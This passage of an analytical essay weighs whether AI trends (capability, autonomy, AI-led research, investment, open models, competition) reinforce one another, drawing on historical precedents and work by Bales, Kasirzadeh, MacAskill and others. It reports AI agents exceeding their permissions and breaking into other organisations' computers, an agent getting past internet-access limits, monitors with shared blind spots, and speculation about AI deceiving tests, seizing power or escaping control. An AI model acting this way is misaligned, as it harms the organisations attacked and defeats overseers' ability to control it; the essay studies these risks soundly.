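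Von Neumann was also sceptical of bans. He argued that useful and harmful techniques are too close to separate, and that an authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban could exist only if nations had already solved their main problems. Joy nevertheless wanted people to give up the most dangerous research. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the 1972 treaty that followed. The Soviet Union signed that treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. The treaty has never had inspectors. The 1993 ban on chemical weapons has them, and they have confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that member states declared. Von Neumann was too pessimistic about bans in general, but biology, which worried Joy more, is harder to inspect.

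Some of Joy's concerns have since become ordinary policy questions. Many suppliers of synthetic DNA have voluntarily checked their orders for dangerous sequences since 2009, and the US government published a framework for such checks in 2024. Since 2014, governments have used United Nations meetings to discuss weapons that choose their own targets. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were far from the robot species Joy imagined, but they took harmful actions that nobody had ordered. Custom-made DNA and AI agents are no longer speculative, so even someone who accepts Nordmann's objection has reason to discuss what could go wrong with them.

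## Whether the trends in AI reinforce one another

Joy named three technologies that were advancing at the same time but mostly described their dangers separately. Writers on AI can easily do the same. Many things about AI are growing fast, as premise 1 requires, but premise 2 also requires that the growth of one makes another grow faster or do more harm.

### Six trends and how to measure them

Six trends come up most often in this debate: the capability of AI models, their autonomy, the use of AI in AI research, investment, the spread of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and competition between companies.

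Epoch AI, a research group, measures capability by combining many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to estimate how strongly AI speeds up its own development. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures autonomy by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's result for one Anthropic model. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* covers Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research AI now leads. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* measures competition using ratings from people who vote for the better of two models' answers.

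| Trend | Recent measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Autonomy | Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR can measure | Anthropic |
| AI's part in AI research | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Mint |
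| Investment | The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Open-weight models | The best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| Competition | The top four companies were within 25 rating points of one another in March 2026 | Stanford HAI |

Most of these figures support premise 1. The leading companies' models are so close that voters would prefer Anthropic's best model to OpenAI's only about 53 per cent of the time. Open-weight models are the exception, because they have fallen further behind the best closed models since 2024. They may still become more dangerous, because a model that stays a year behind the best ones still reaches the same capabilities a year later.

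Some of these six trends overlap. A more capable model can usually work alone for longer, so the ECI and METR's task lengths partly measure the same thing, and AI's part in research grows with both. Investment, free sharing of software and commercial rivalry each have a long history of their own, so they are more likely to have separate origins.

CFG, a European think tank, lists four other trends that it calls "mutually reinforcing": better hardware, more efficient algorithms and use of data, rising investment, and new ways of training models. It estimates that each year the computing power used for training grows four- or fivefold and algorithms become about three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 12- to 15-fold. Most of that gain comes from multiplying the two. From a starting level of 1, a 4.5-fold increase in computing power alone would add 3.5 and a threefold increase in efficiency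 alone would add 2, but together they add 12.5.

But trends can multiply one another's effects without reinforcing one another. For example, better algorithms can make each chip more valuable without leading anyone to build more chips. All four of CFG's trends also contribute to the same result, more capable AI, so they are not separate dangers even if they do reinforce one another.

### AI speeding up AI research

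Anthropic rated its research on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the "leads" level, a person gives a general instruction and supervises while AI does most of the task. By August 2026, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 (close collaboration) or above, but none had reached AL5. The company based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports Anthropic's own caution that AI companies have no standard method for such measurements and that letting AI systems judge AI's work is risky.

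Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company's bottleneck is now the people who review the code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes the writing eight times faster, the project still takes 56 per cent as long as before, so its pace less than doubles. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

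Most technologies have some feedback loop, since people use computers to design computers. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI has something stronger, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. AI progress would then keep speeding up even if companies added no more researchers or chips. In their model, this happens if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

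Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of capability. Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent.

For the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues use 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Good ideas become harder to find, so researchers have had to triple their effort for every tripling of efficiency to keep the pace steady. The last term is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 ECI points. The loop therefore sustains itself if a gain of 7 points makes research effort about three times as effective, which is roughly 15 per cent per point.

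There is almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from a staff survey. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive by the time of Mythos Preview, whereas early 2025 models had no clear effect. This fourfold gain, spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, comes to about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, tripling efficiency would make research effort only about 1.9 times as effective, and progress would slow unless companies kept adding people and chips.

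The survey probably overstates the gain. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. In 2025 Becker and colleagues found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. However, an average can hide a recent rise. If the first 8 points had no effect and the last 8 produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent rate would be about 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold.

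The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that efficiency improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold, if one counts every stage of training. In the same formula, that would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold, each unit of effort is achieving less, and the threshold is higher. Researchers have measured this link, but not accurately enough to tell whether it is above or below the threshold.

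AI may also speed up only part of the research. It helps most with tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster, and some of these gains soon run out. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve quickly at such narrow tasks while work that is harder to check lags behind. But there is some evidence of progress beyond coding. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models.

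This loop matters for the convergence of risks mainly because faster progress would leave people less time to respond to other dangers. METR notes that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it, so the absence of AL5 work is little reassurance. Stanford HAI reports that governance, testing and education are already struggling to keep pace with AI.

### Capability and investment

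The link from investment to capability is one of the best measured. Among the models that Epoch AI has studied, those trained with ten times as much computing power score about 15 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The main weakness of this evidence is that, since 2024, few companies have disclosed how much computing power they used.

For the two trends to reinforce each other, capability must also attract money. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, nearly as fast as the stock of chips. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investors, rather than customers, provide most of the money the companies spend. These investors are paying for what they expect future models to do, and they could change their minds quickly.

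They have some reason for doubt. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening so far, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. That is weak evidence, since investment booms usually show no flattening until shortly before they end.

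Capability plausibly attracts investment, but nobody has measured how much money a given improvement brings in. This loop would also work in reverse, because investors disappointed by current models could stop funding the next ones. The loop matters to the convergence of risks mainly because, as Tooze described, people who have staked a great deal of money on growth have a reason to resist a pause.

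### Open models and dependence on a few suppliers

CFG argues that open-weight models magnify the risks from more capable AI, because a developer cannot enforce safety rules or control how people use a model after releasing it. This follows from how such models work, though the amount of harm is unknown. But using AI to speed up AI research could weaken the effect. CFG expects open-weight developers to fall behind if progress becomes very fast, since closed companies would use their best models to extend their lead. Two of the six trends may therefore work against each other.

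If closed companies pull ahead, customers will depend on fewer models. CFG warns of this loss of diversity, which could create the kind of common-mode failure that the rating agencies' software caused before 2008. Thousands of firms might build the same flaw into their hiring, accounting and computer security, and discover it at the same time. Open models would reduce this risk only if firms chose different ones.

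The checks on AI could share a weakness as well. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor examined every action before the agents carried it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 decisions. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passed about 50 of them to people.

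A second AI check adds nothing if it is done by a copy of the same model with the same blind spots, just as pooling two loans gave no protection when they always defaulted together. AI systems plausibly share weaknesses in this way, but the published figures do not include how often the agents and the monitors make the same mistake.

### Competition and safety

Competition would make the other dangers worse if companies neglected safety to keep up with their rivals. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has argued that one company pausing alone would only change who leads. Four companies are so close together that one of them could easily lose first place by delaying a few months.

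Yet OpenAI did stop some of its work. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and it paused again in September after an agent got past the limits on its internet access. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

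These decisions count against the view that competition makes it impossible to stop. OpenAI gave up time and a product while its rivals were still releasing models. But the company paused only after its agents had caused trouble, and it might have taken more care earlier if it had not been in a race. The pauses are better evidence of how a company responds to a visible failure than of the safety work it does beforehand.

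A falling share of spending on safety would be better evidence of harm from competition. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its AI research computing for safety work, and 12 per cent of the computing for research done by AI itself. Business Today reports that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, because some safety research depends more on people than on computers. Data from one week at one company can't show whether the share falls as rivals get closer, so this link remains plausible but unmeasured.

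### Biology and autonomy

One randomised laboratory trial has tested Amodei's fear that AI could give a lone attacker the skills of a virologist. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices a series of tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic material. Four of the 77 who could use AI models as well as the internet completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 who could use only the internet.

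So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When the researchers combined the results for individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.7 to 2.6, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit. The models also date from mid-2025, and companies have released much more capable ones since. The trial is a reason to doubt that the AI of 2025 enabled novices to do a virologist's work, but it is weak evidence about the AI of late 2026. The link from AI capability to biological attack is still a forecast, though experiments can test it.

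Capability and autonomy have already combined to do damage. In 2026, agents from several AI companies acted outside their permissions, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers. An agent can do serious harm of this kind only if it is capable enough to find a security flaw and also ignores its instructions. Nobody knows how often this happens. Companies are running more agents and watching them more closely, so the number of known incidents would rise even if each agent behaved as well as before. Because both properties belong to the same models, this case is more like one technology becoming more dangerous as it improves, as when faster cars crash harder, than like two technologies combining, as the warhead and the rocket did.

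### Bales on harms that weaken the response

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, takes a broader view and asks how the effects of AI on society could combine into a disaster. His model consists of three claims:

1. AI will cause several kinds of harm that are useful to consider separately.
2. These harms will interact, so that together they are much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
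3. The total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The harms Bales lists include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, lower wages, and the concentration of wealth and power. Although AI contributes to all of them, many can count as separate trends that it speeds up rather than side effects of one technology, because people were already spreading disinformation and breaking into computers before modern AI. Bales admits that the division is partly a matter of convenience, since one could also count disinformation on Monday and disinformation on Tuesday as two harms.

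Bales supports the second claim with a general mechanism, in which some harms reduce society's capacity to respond and so make all the others worse. He doesn't go through the harms in pairs, such as a cyberattack that releases the instructions for a weapon. For example, an emergency team that can deal with 100 incidents a month could handle 60 cyberattacks or 60 industrial accidents. If both happen in the same month, 20 incidents get no response, and the harm from those 20 comes entirely from the interaction.

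Bales describes four ways AI could reduce response capacity, one of which is by breaking the social contract. If AI increases unemployment and inequality, more people will compete for a limited number of elite positions. Those who fail may try to overthrow the system with support from a discontented public, and the unrest weakens the state. He takes this argument from historical work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson.

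AI harms could also exhaust the people and institutions that deal with them. A series of disasters can make people give up, and Covid-19 at its worst left British hospitals with little spare capacity. The pandemic had a similar effect on a small scale in Kenya, where it delayed the pesticide for fighting the 2020 locust invasion.

Rich people might fail to act because they can buy protection from the harm. An accident that closes a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one. Similarly, better-off families in industrial Britain moved to the suburbs while local taxpayers refused to pay for sewers.

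Finally, disinformation and rapid change could make it harder for people to agree on what is happening and what to do. The evidence for this was thin when Bales finished the paper in February 2025. He thought that AI-written disinformation was about as persuasive as text written by people, but that disinformation campaigns had probably not affected elections much.

History shows that societies can lose response capacity in at least the first three ways, but not that AI is causing or will cause such losses. Bales claims only that the danger is plausible enough to deserve more study, and compares his method to the way NASA engineers list how a space mission could fail.

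His model also depends on several assumptions that he does not defend: that AI will rapidly become more capable and more widely used, that no single actor will dominate the world at the start, that events will move slowly enough for people to follow, and that AI agents will not pursue their goals without limit. The assumption about speed matters most here. If AI research became self-sustaining in the way Cunningham and colleagues describe, events might soon move too fast for the model to apply, so the dangers in the two arguments can't simply be added together.

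Bales also sets aside most of the ways AI might help. It could improve computer security or make governments more competent, and a serious accident could lead to regulation that prevents other harms. This is reasonable because he wants to understand the worst cases, but we cannot tell from his model whether the interactions would do more harm than good overall, and the interaction, I, could be negative.

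The third claim is the most speculative, as Bales says himself. He suggests that power could become permanently concentrated in a few hands, or that competing groups could delegate more and more decisions to AI until nobody was in control. AI systems could also seize power, which would require less capability in a society already in crisis. In this last case, the polycrisis adds to the older argument about an AI takeover rather than replacing it.

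### Kasirzadeh on slow accumulation

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two ways AI could destroy civilisation. In a decisive catastrophe, one extremely powerful system causes sudden ruin. In an accumulative one, smaller harms gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. The accumulative type resembles the Cascade researchers' account of slow stresses and a sudden trigger, with AI causing most of the stresses.

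Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an invented scenario set in 2040. Nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed trust, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, people do not believe official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

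Each step could cause the next, but a scenario in which every step goes badly is not evidence that most of them will. NotPetya also spread worldwide through shared software. It did relatively little lasting damage because Maersk's staff could handle orders by hand and banks could still lend to the companies it hit. For the 2040 scenario to happen, most such fallbacks would have to disappear first. Kasirzadeh argues that each earlier harm uses up some of society's resilience, but does not estimate how much resilience there is or how quickly it is running out.

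Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can now spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, because economies and supply chains largely recovered.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many small harms or predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and that regulators could watch for early warning signs in each sector and share what they find. This monitoring would take better models than anyone has now. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating the feedback loops on a computer and checking the results against historical data and controlled experiments. Until someone does that, it is conjecture that the separate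 links between AI trends will combine into a single worldwide collapse. Better evidence for some of the links, such as AI's growing part in its own development, does little to change that.

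## How AI compares with the past cases in speed, breadth and autonomy

Steam and coal reinforced each other, as did warheads and missiles, so AI would not be unprecedented just because its trends did the same. Premise 3 is the further claim that no past technology combined such trends in this way or to this degree. The table compares AI with the four main historical cases.

| | British industrial towns | War in 1914 | Nuclear missiles | 2008 crisis | AI |
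|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years from first use to dangerous combination | About 70 (mine pumps in 1712, steam mills in towns from the 1780s) | About 75 (railways in 1825, mass armies with modern guns by 1900) | About 15 (bomb in 1945, missiles around 1960) | About 35 (pooled mortgages in 1970, subprime CDOs by the mid-2000s) | About 4 from ChatGPT, 70 from the first AI programs |
| Time left for decisions | Decades | Two to four days | 3 to 30 minutes | Days or weeks | Perhaps minutes in a computer attack, years for jobs |
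| Activities affected | Most manufacturing and transport | War and diplomacy | War and diplomacy, though a war would affect everything | Credit, and through it most businesses | Most work with words, images or code |
| Who controls it | Mine and factory owners | Governments and generals | A few governments | Banks, insurers and rating agencies | A few companies for the best models, anyone for open-weight ones |
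| Physical bottleneck | Coal and iron | Track and trains | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Almost none | Chips and electricity to build a model, almost nothing to copy one |
| Acts without orders | No | No | No, though false data set off alerts | Partly, since contracts triggered payments | Sometimes |
| Helps to improve itself | Yes, engines helped to make coal and iron for more engines | Little | A little, through cheaper chips | Little | Yes, it does part of the research |
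| Can people undo it? | Yes, over decades | Mobilisation was hard to stop | Not a launch, but treaties cut the arsenals | Largely, with public money | A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but not one it has released |

The first row depends on when we start counting. Researchers were writing AI programs by 1956, so AI may have taken as long as steam to become dangerous. The shorter figure also depends on counting the 2026 break-ins as the dangerous combination, although they did not come from separate trends.

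AI stands out from the past cases because it sometimes acts without orders and does research on its own successors. Many writers think it also stands out for speed, but they disagree about what is speeding up. Some past cases are more extreme than AI in some respects. Missiles leave less time for a decision that could kill millions, and mortgage securities needed even less equipment.

### A century in a decade

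MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten years.

Their argument starts from growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that better algorithms and more computing power for training together make AI models more than ten times as efficient each year, and that the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold a year. If companies used all of these gains to run more copies of equally good models, the number of AIs doing research would grow 25-fold a year.

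Rapid growth in AI research effort has little effect while AI does a tiny share of research, but a very large effect once that share has grown. Suppose people supply 100 units of research effort and AI supplies 1, and that human effort grows about 4% a year while AI effort grows 25-fold. After one year AI supplies 25 units, and after two years it supplies 625, while people supply 108.

More effort does not produce progress in proportion, so MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic model:

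growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. Researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast. Ideas also become harder to find, so each time the level of technology doubles, the same researchers improve it at about a fifth of the previous rate.

In this model, making progress ten times faster takes an immediate 21.5-fold increase in research effort. Effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year to keep up the pace, which multiplies it by another 29 over a decade, for a total increase of about 620-fold. Even in the cautious scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In the model, that increase produces more than 300 years of progress.

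Research requires more than thought, because drug trials take time and laboratories need equipment and people to run it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these limits would slow progress, but they argue that a century of progress could still happen in a decade because their claim concerns the average pace. This argument is weaker if the fast fields depend on the slow ones. New drug designs, for example, are of little use to patients until someone has tested them. The calculation also begins only when AI matches human research effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is likely within two decades but cannot show.

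They illustrate how such a pace would affect decisions by imagining the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The faster pace matters because people's thinking and institutions' schedules don't speed up with it. In 2020 the US drug regulator held its key meeting on the first Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice. At ten times the pace of progress, a month's delay would be like ten months today.

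### Why the effects may still be slow

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue the opposite in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They divide technological change into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations and laws gradually adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so the effects on society could take decades even if researchers invented new methods arbitrarily fast.

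Their main precedent is the electrification of factories, as the economic historian Paul David described it in 1990. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear. At first, many factory owners saved little because they only replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The larger gains came when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the whole factory around the flow of production, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

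Adoption can be slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help in an early warning. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar loop of practice and correction because each error could kill someone.

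Narayanan and Kapoor add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that self-improving AI would not remove these limits, because they lie outside the AI system. For example, a model cannot rewrite a hospital's procedures by improving its own design.

Both pairs of writers could be right, since MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast the speed of invention, while Narayanan and Kapoor forecast the speed of economic and social change. They disagree more sharply about danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear, among other things, that fast research will produce new weapons, which can do great harm without wide adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that most risks come from deploying AI, so the speed of development matters less.

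In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that their argument about slow adoption applies to jobs but not to misuse. They acknowledged that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. They said the danger from misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared. They also wrote that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and that rival states can match the best models within months.

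This makes slow diffusion less reassuring, because defence usually does require organisations to change. A hospital has to fund and install security software and train its staff, while a criminal needs to find only one vulnerable computer. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations adapt slowly, the delay that protects jobs for now may also cause defenders to fall behind.

The Hugging Face break-in also counts against the view that risk comes mainly from deployment, because OpenAI was still testing the agents and no customer had adopted them when the harm occurred. A test with access to the outside world could be called a kind of deployment, but then deployment can begin inside the laboratory, and slow adoption allows much less time than it seemed to.

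### Invention, use and dependence

Figures on how fast AI is spreading often don't separate people who have tried it from people who depend on it and can no longer easily stop. With electricity, dependence came decades after first use. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half by 1919. Once a factory owner had removed the old shafts and belts, the factory depended on electricity, and a power cut stopped the work.

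AI has gained users remarkably fast. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in history. He estimates that only about 10 per cent of the world's people owned a personal computer by the mid-1990s, nearly two decades after they went on sale, and that the internet took about 25 years to reach half the world.

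In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent in three years. But ChatGPT was free to people who already had a phone and an internet connection, whereas early buyers of a personal computer had to spend a lot of money. AI also accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes in a 40-hour week. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, measured by intensity of use, AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer did.

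Companies have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, fewer than 4 per cent of firms said they used AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and about 9 per cent did by mid-2025. The bureau later asked about any business use, and close to a fifth of firms said yes, though part of that increase came from the broader wording.

Even keen users can be slow to take up the best tools. By mid-2025, OpenAI had been offering "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, for months. According to O'Reilly, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 per cent of its paying users chose them on a given day. Narayanan offers this as evidence that habits hold back a technology more than its capabilities do. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which decided for the user when to reason, and use of reasoning models rose sharply. This also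 shows that a software company can remove a barrier quickly, whereas a maker of electric motors could not quickly rearrange every customer's factory.

Dependence matters most for the convergence of risks. NotPetya did so much damage because companies could barely operate without their networks. Some people show early signs of a milder dependence on AI. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users who had built their work around it protested until it was brought back. Most of them could presumably have switched to another model. A company that has dismissed its translators or forgotten how to do its accounts by hand would find it harder to stop using AI, and we cannot learn from user counts how many companies are in that position.

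### Makrehchi's tests for a break with the past

Makrehchi proposes five tests of whether AI is still following the pattern of earlier technologies. He wrote them in 2025, and some of the evidence is newer:

| Test | Sign of a break | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecastability | Simple models of how AI improves with scale fail in many fields | No break, since more computing power still brings fairly predictable gains |
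| Self-improvement | AI materially improves its own training, testing or use without human oversight | Partly met, since AI does much of this work but people still supervise it |
| Governance | Harm grows faster than oversight | Unclear, since tests have caught dangerous behaviour but have also caused harm |
| Resources | Chips, energy and data stop limiting progress | No break, since companies still compete for chips and power |
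| Absorption | Change overwhelms jobs, schools and law within months | No general break in jobs, though schools and lawmakers are struggling |

In a 2026 essay, the journalist Derek Thompson points out that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whose work once seemed easy to automate. His wider case, as Kapoor and Narayanan summarise it, is that American unemployment is below 5 per cent and economic growth is average. National figures like these can hide losses in particular occupations, and they do not measure the effects of AI that companies have not yet released.

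AI passes more of these tests than it fails, but the tests have no thresholds. Makrehchi does not say how much oversight must disappear for AI to meet the self-improvement test. The forecastability test is also weaker than it looks, because fast growth can be predictable. MacAskill and Moorhouse project more than a century of progress in a decade even in their cautious scenario, where AI research effort grows steadily and more slowly than it does now.

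The tests also measure how orderly a change is, not how dangerous it is. Nuclear missiles would have passed most of them in 1960. Engineers could predict the force of a warhead, uranium and plutonium were scarce, missiles did not design other missiles, and schools and labour markets changed little. Makrehchi allows for this by treating AI, like nuclear technology, as manageable in ordinary use but capable of rare disasters. He notes that no past transition, from writing to the internet, permanently escaped control. That is evidence against an unstoppable break, but it doesn't rule out a catastrophe while institutions adapt.

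### The nearest precedent for each unusual feature

Tools have long helped people make better tools. Machine-tool makers, for example, used lathes to build more accurate lathes. Most such feedback loops soon fade. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959. It saved researchers time, including those at Xerox who were developing the next photocopier, but the gain was so small that the loop faded almost immediately. They give about even odds that AI will be different, with each improvement in its software leading to a larger one.

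In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) compares AI that could develop its own successor to a 3D printer company. He thinks such AI might arrive soon and would utterly transform the economy. A lathe or a printer can produce parts for a better machine, but people still have to design it. AI already does some of the design, so it is new in kind, but only partly while people choose the goals and check the results. The change in degree is easier to establish, because AI can help with many parts of its own development, while a photocopier could help with only a few.

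Animals and software were spreading without human help long before AI agents. Rabbits overran Australia, and brown tree snakes wiped out native species on Guam. In 1988 a graduate student released a worm, a program that copies itself, onto the internet. It spread to thousands of the roughly 60,000 connected computers, and he could not stop it. AI agents that copied themselves would therefore be new mainly in degree. Older worms rely on particular flaws and fail on computers where those flaws have been fixed, but a capable agent could look for another flaw, which would make it harder to stop.

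Private companies with great public power are not new. The British East India Company began as a trading firm and came to keep its own army, collect taxes and make laws across large parts of India. No AI company has powers close to these. The more relevant similarity is that the people with legal authority over a company may find that using it would do too much damage. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 90 per cent of the staff threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within five days. But this problem is not new either, since shareholders, employees and customers have forced boards to back down in many industries.

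Machines that do harm faster than people can respond also have precedents. On 1 August 2012, a mistake at the trading firm Knight Capital left old test code active on one server. The firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes while its staff tried to work out what to switch off. But that code was only carrying out its instructions at the wrong time. The Hugging Face agents chose a course of action that nobody had given them, which is new in kind among machines.

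People and animals have always acted without orders. The Praetorian Guard, which was supposed to protect the Roman emperors, murdered one of them and auctioned his throne. In 2023 Russia's Wagner Group, a private army that the government had armed for years, rebelled and marched towards Moscow. Rulers knew roughly what such soldiers wanted, usually money, status or safety. People who use AI agents cannot assume that the agents want anything, or that a person would recognise what they want.

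AI's breadth and the ease of copying it are mostly differences of degree. Electricity also changed work in nearly every industry and home, and a published recipe for an explosive can be copied freely and never withdrawn. An open-weight model can also explain the recipe and correct a user's mistakes, which could matter a great deal to a beginner. AI has gained users faster than the personal computer or the internet did, but it is uncertain whether organisations have come to rely on it any faster. If AI produced a century of progress in a decade, that speed would be unprecedented in degree.

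### Whether precedents for the parts add up to one for the whole

Several of these examples come from James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), which lists 13 ways AI far more intelligent than people could cause a catastrophe and gives historical or natural precedents for each. Such an AI could, for example, seize power, deceive its overseers, act too fast for people to intervene, become too important to switch off, or drift from its makers' aims. Miller, who says he wrote the essay with extensive help from AI, wants to show that such fears extend known patterns.

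Some of his precedents share a mechanism with the AI risk. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and reduced a car's pollution only during them. An AI model that behaved well only when it recognised a safety test would mislead inspectors in the same way, although people planned Volkswagen's deception. The internet's system for directing traffic between networks, which dates from 1989, has no built-in security. Engineers have patched it ever since because switching it off would cut everyone's connection. A company or government could have to keep using unsafe AI for much the same reason.

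Other entries are only loose analogies. A fungus that makes an ant climb a plant before killing it has little in common with a computer program that persuades people to change their minds. The ant example may help readers imagine losing control of their own aims, but it isn't evidence of how easily AI could cause that.

The examples are also nearly all disasters. A reader objected that the essay should have covered successful defences, and Miller agreed. Miller lists mercenaries who betrayed their employers, but the Swiss Guard, for example, has protected popes for five centuries without seizing the papacy. Because the essay includes few such successes, it can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not that it is likely.

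Even perfect precedents for each individual risk would not be a precedent for the risks combined. Miller's 13 risks form 78 pairs, but his examples mostly illustrate one risk at a time. In the formula for converging risks, they provide some evidence about H(A) and H(B) but little about the interaction, I. Yet the fact that AI's parts have never come together before doesn't necessarily make it uniquely new, because nuclear missiles also combined familiar parts into something new. In 1945 there were precedents for heavy bombing and for long-range rockets, but none for a half-hour warning of nuclear attack.

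Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that no earlier technology combined dangerous trends in a similar way. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that no earlier machine both chose harmful actions nobody had ordered and helped design its successor. Today's AI does both only to a limited extent and under human supervision, and nobody has shown that the two abilities make each other more dangerous.

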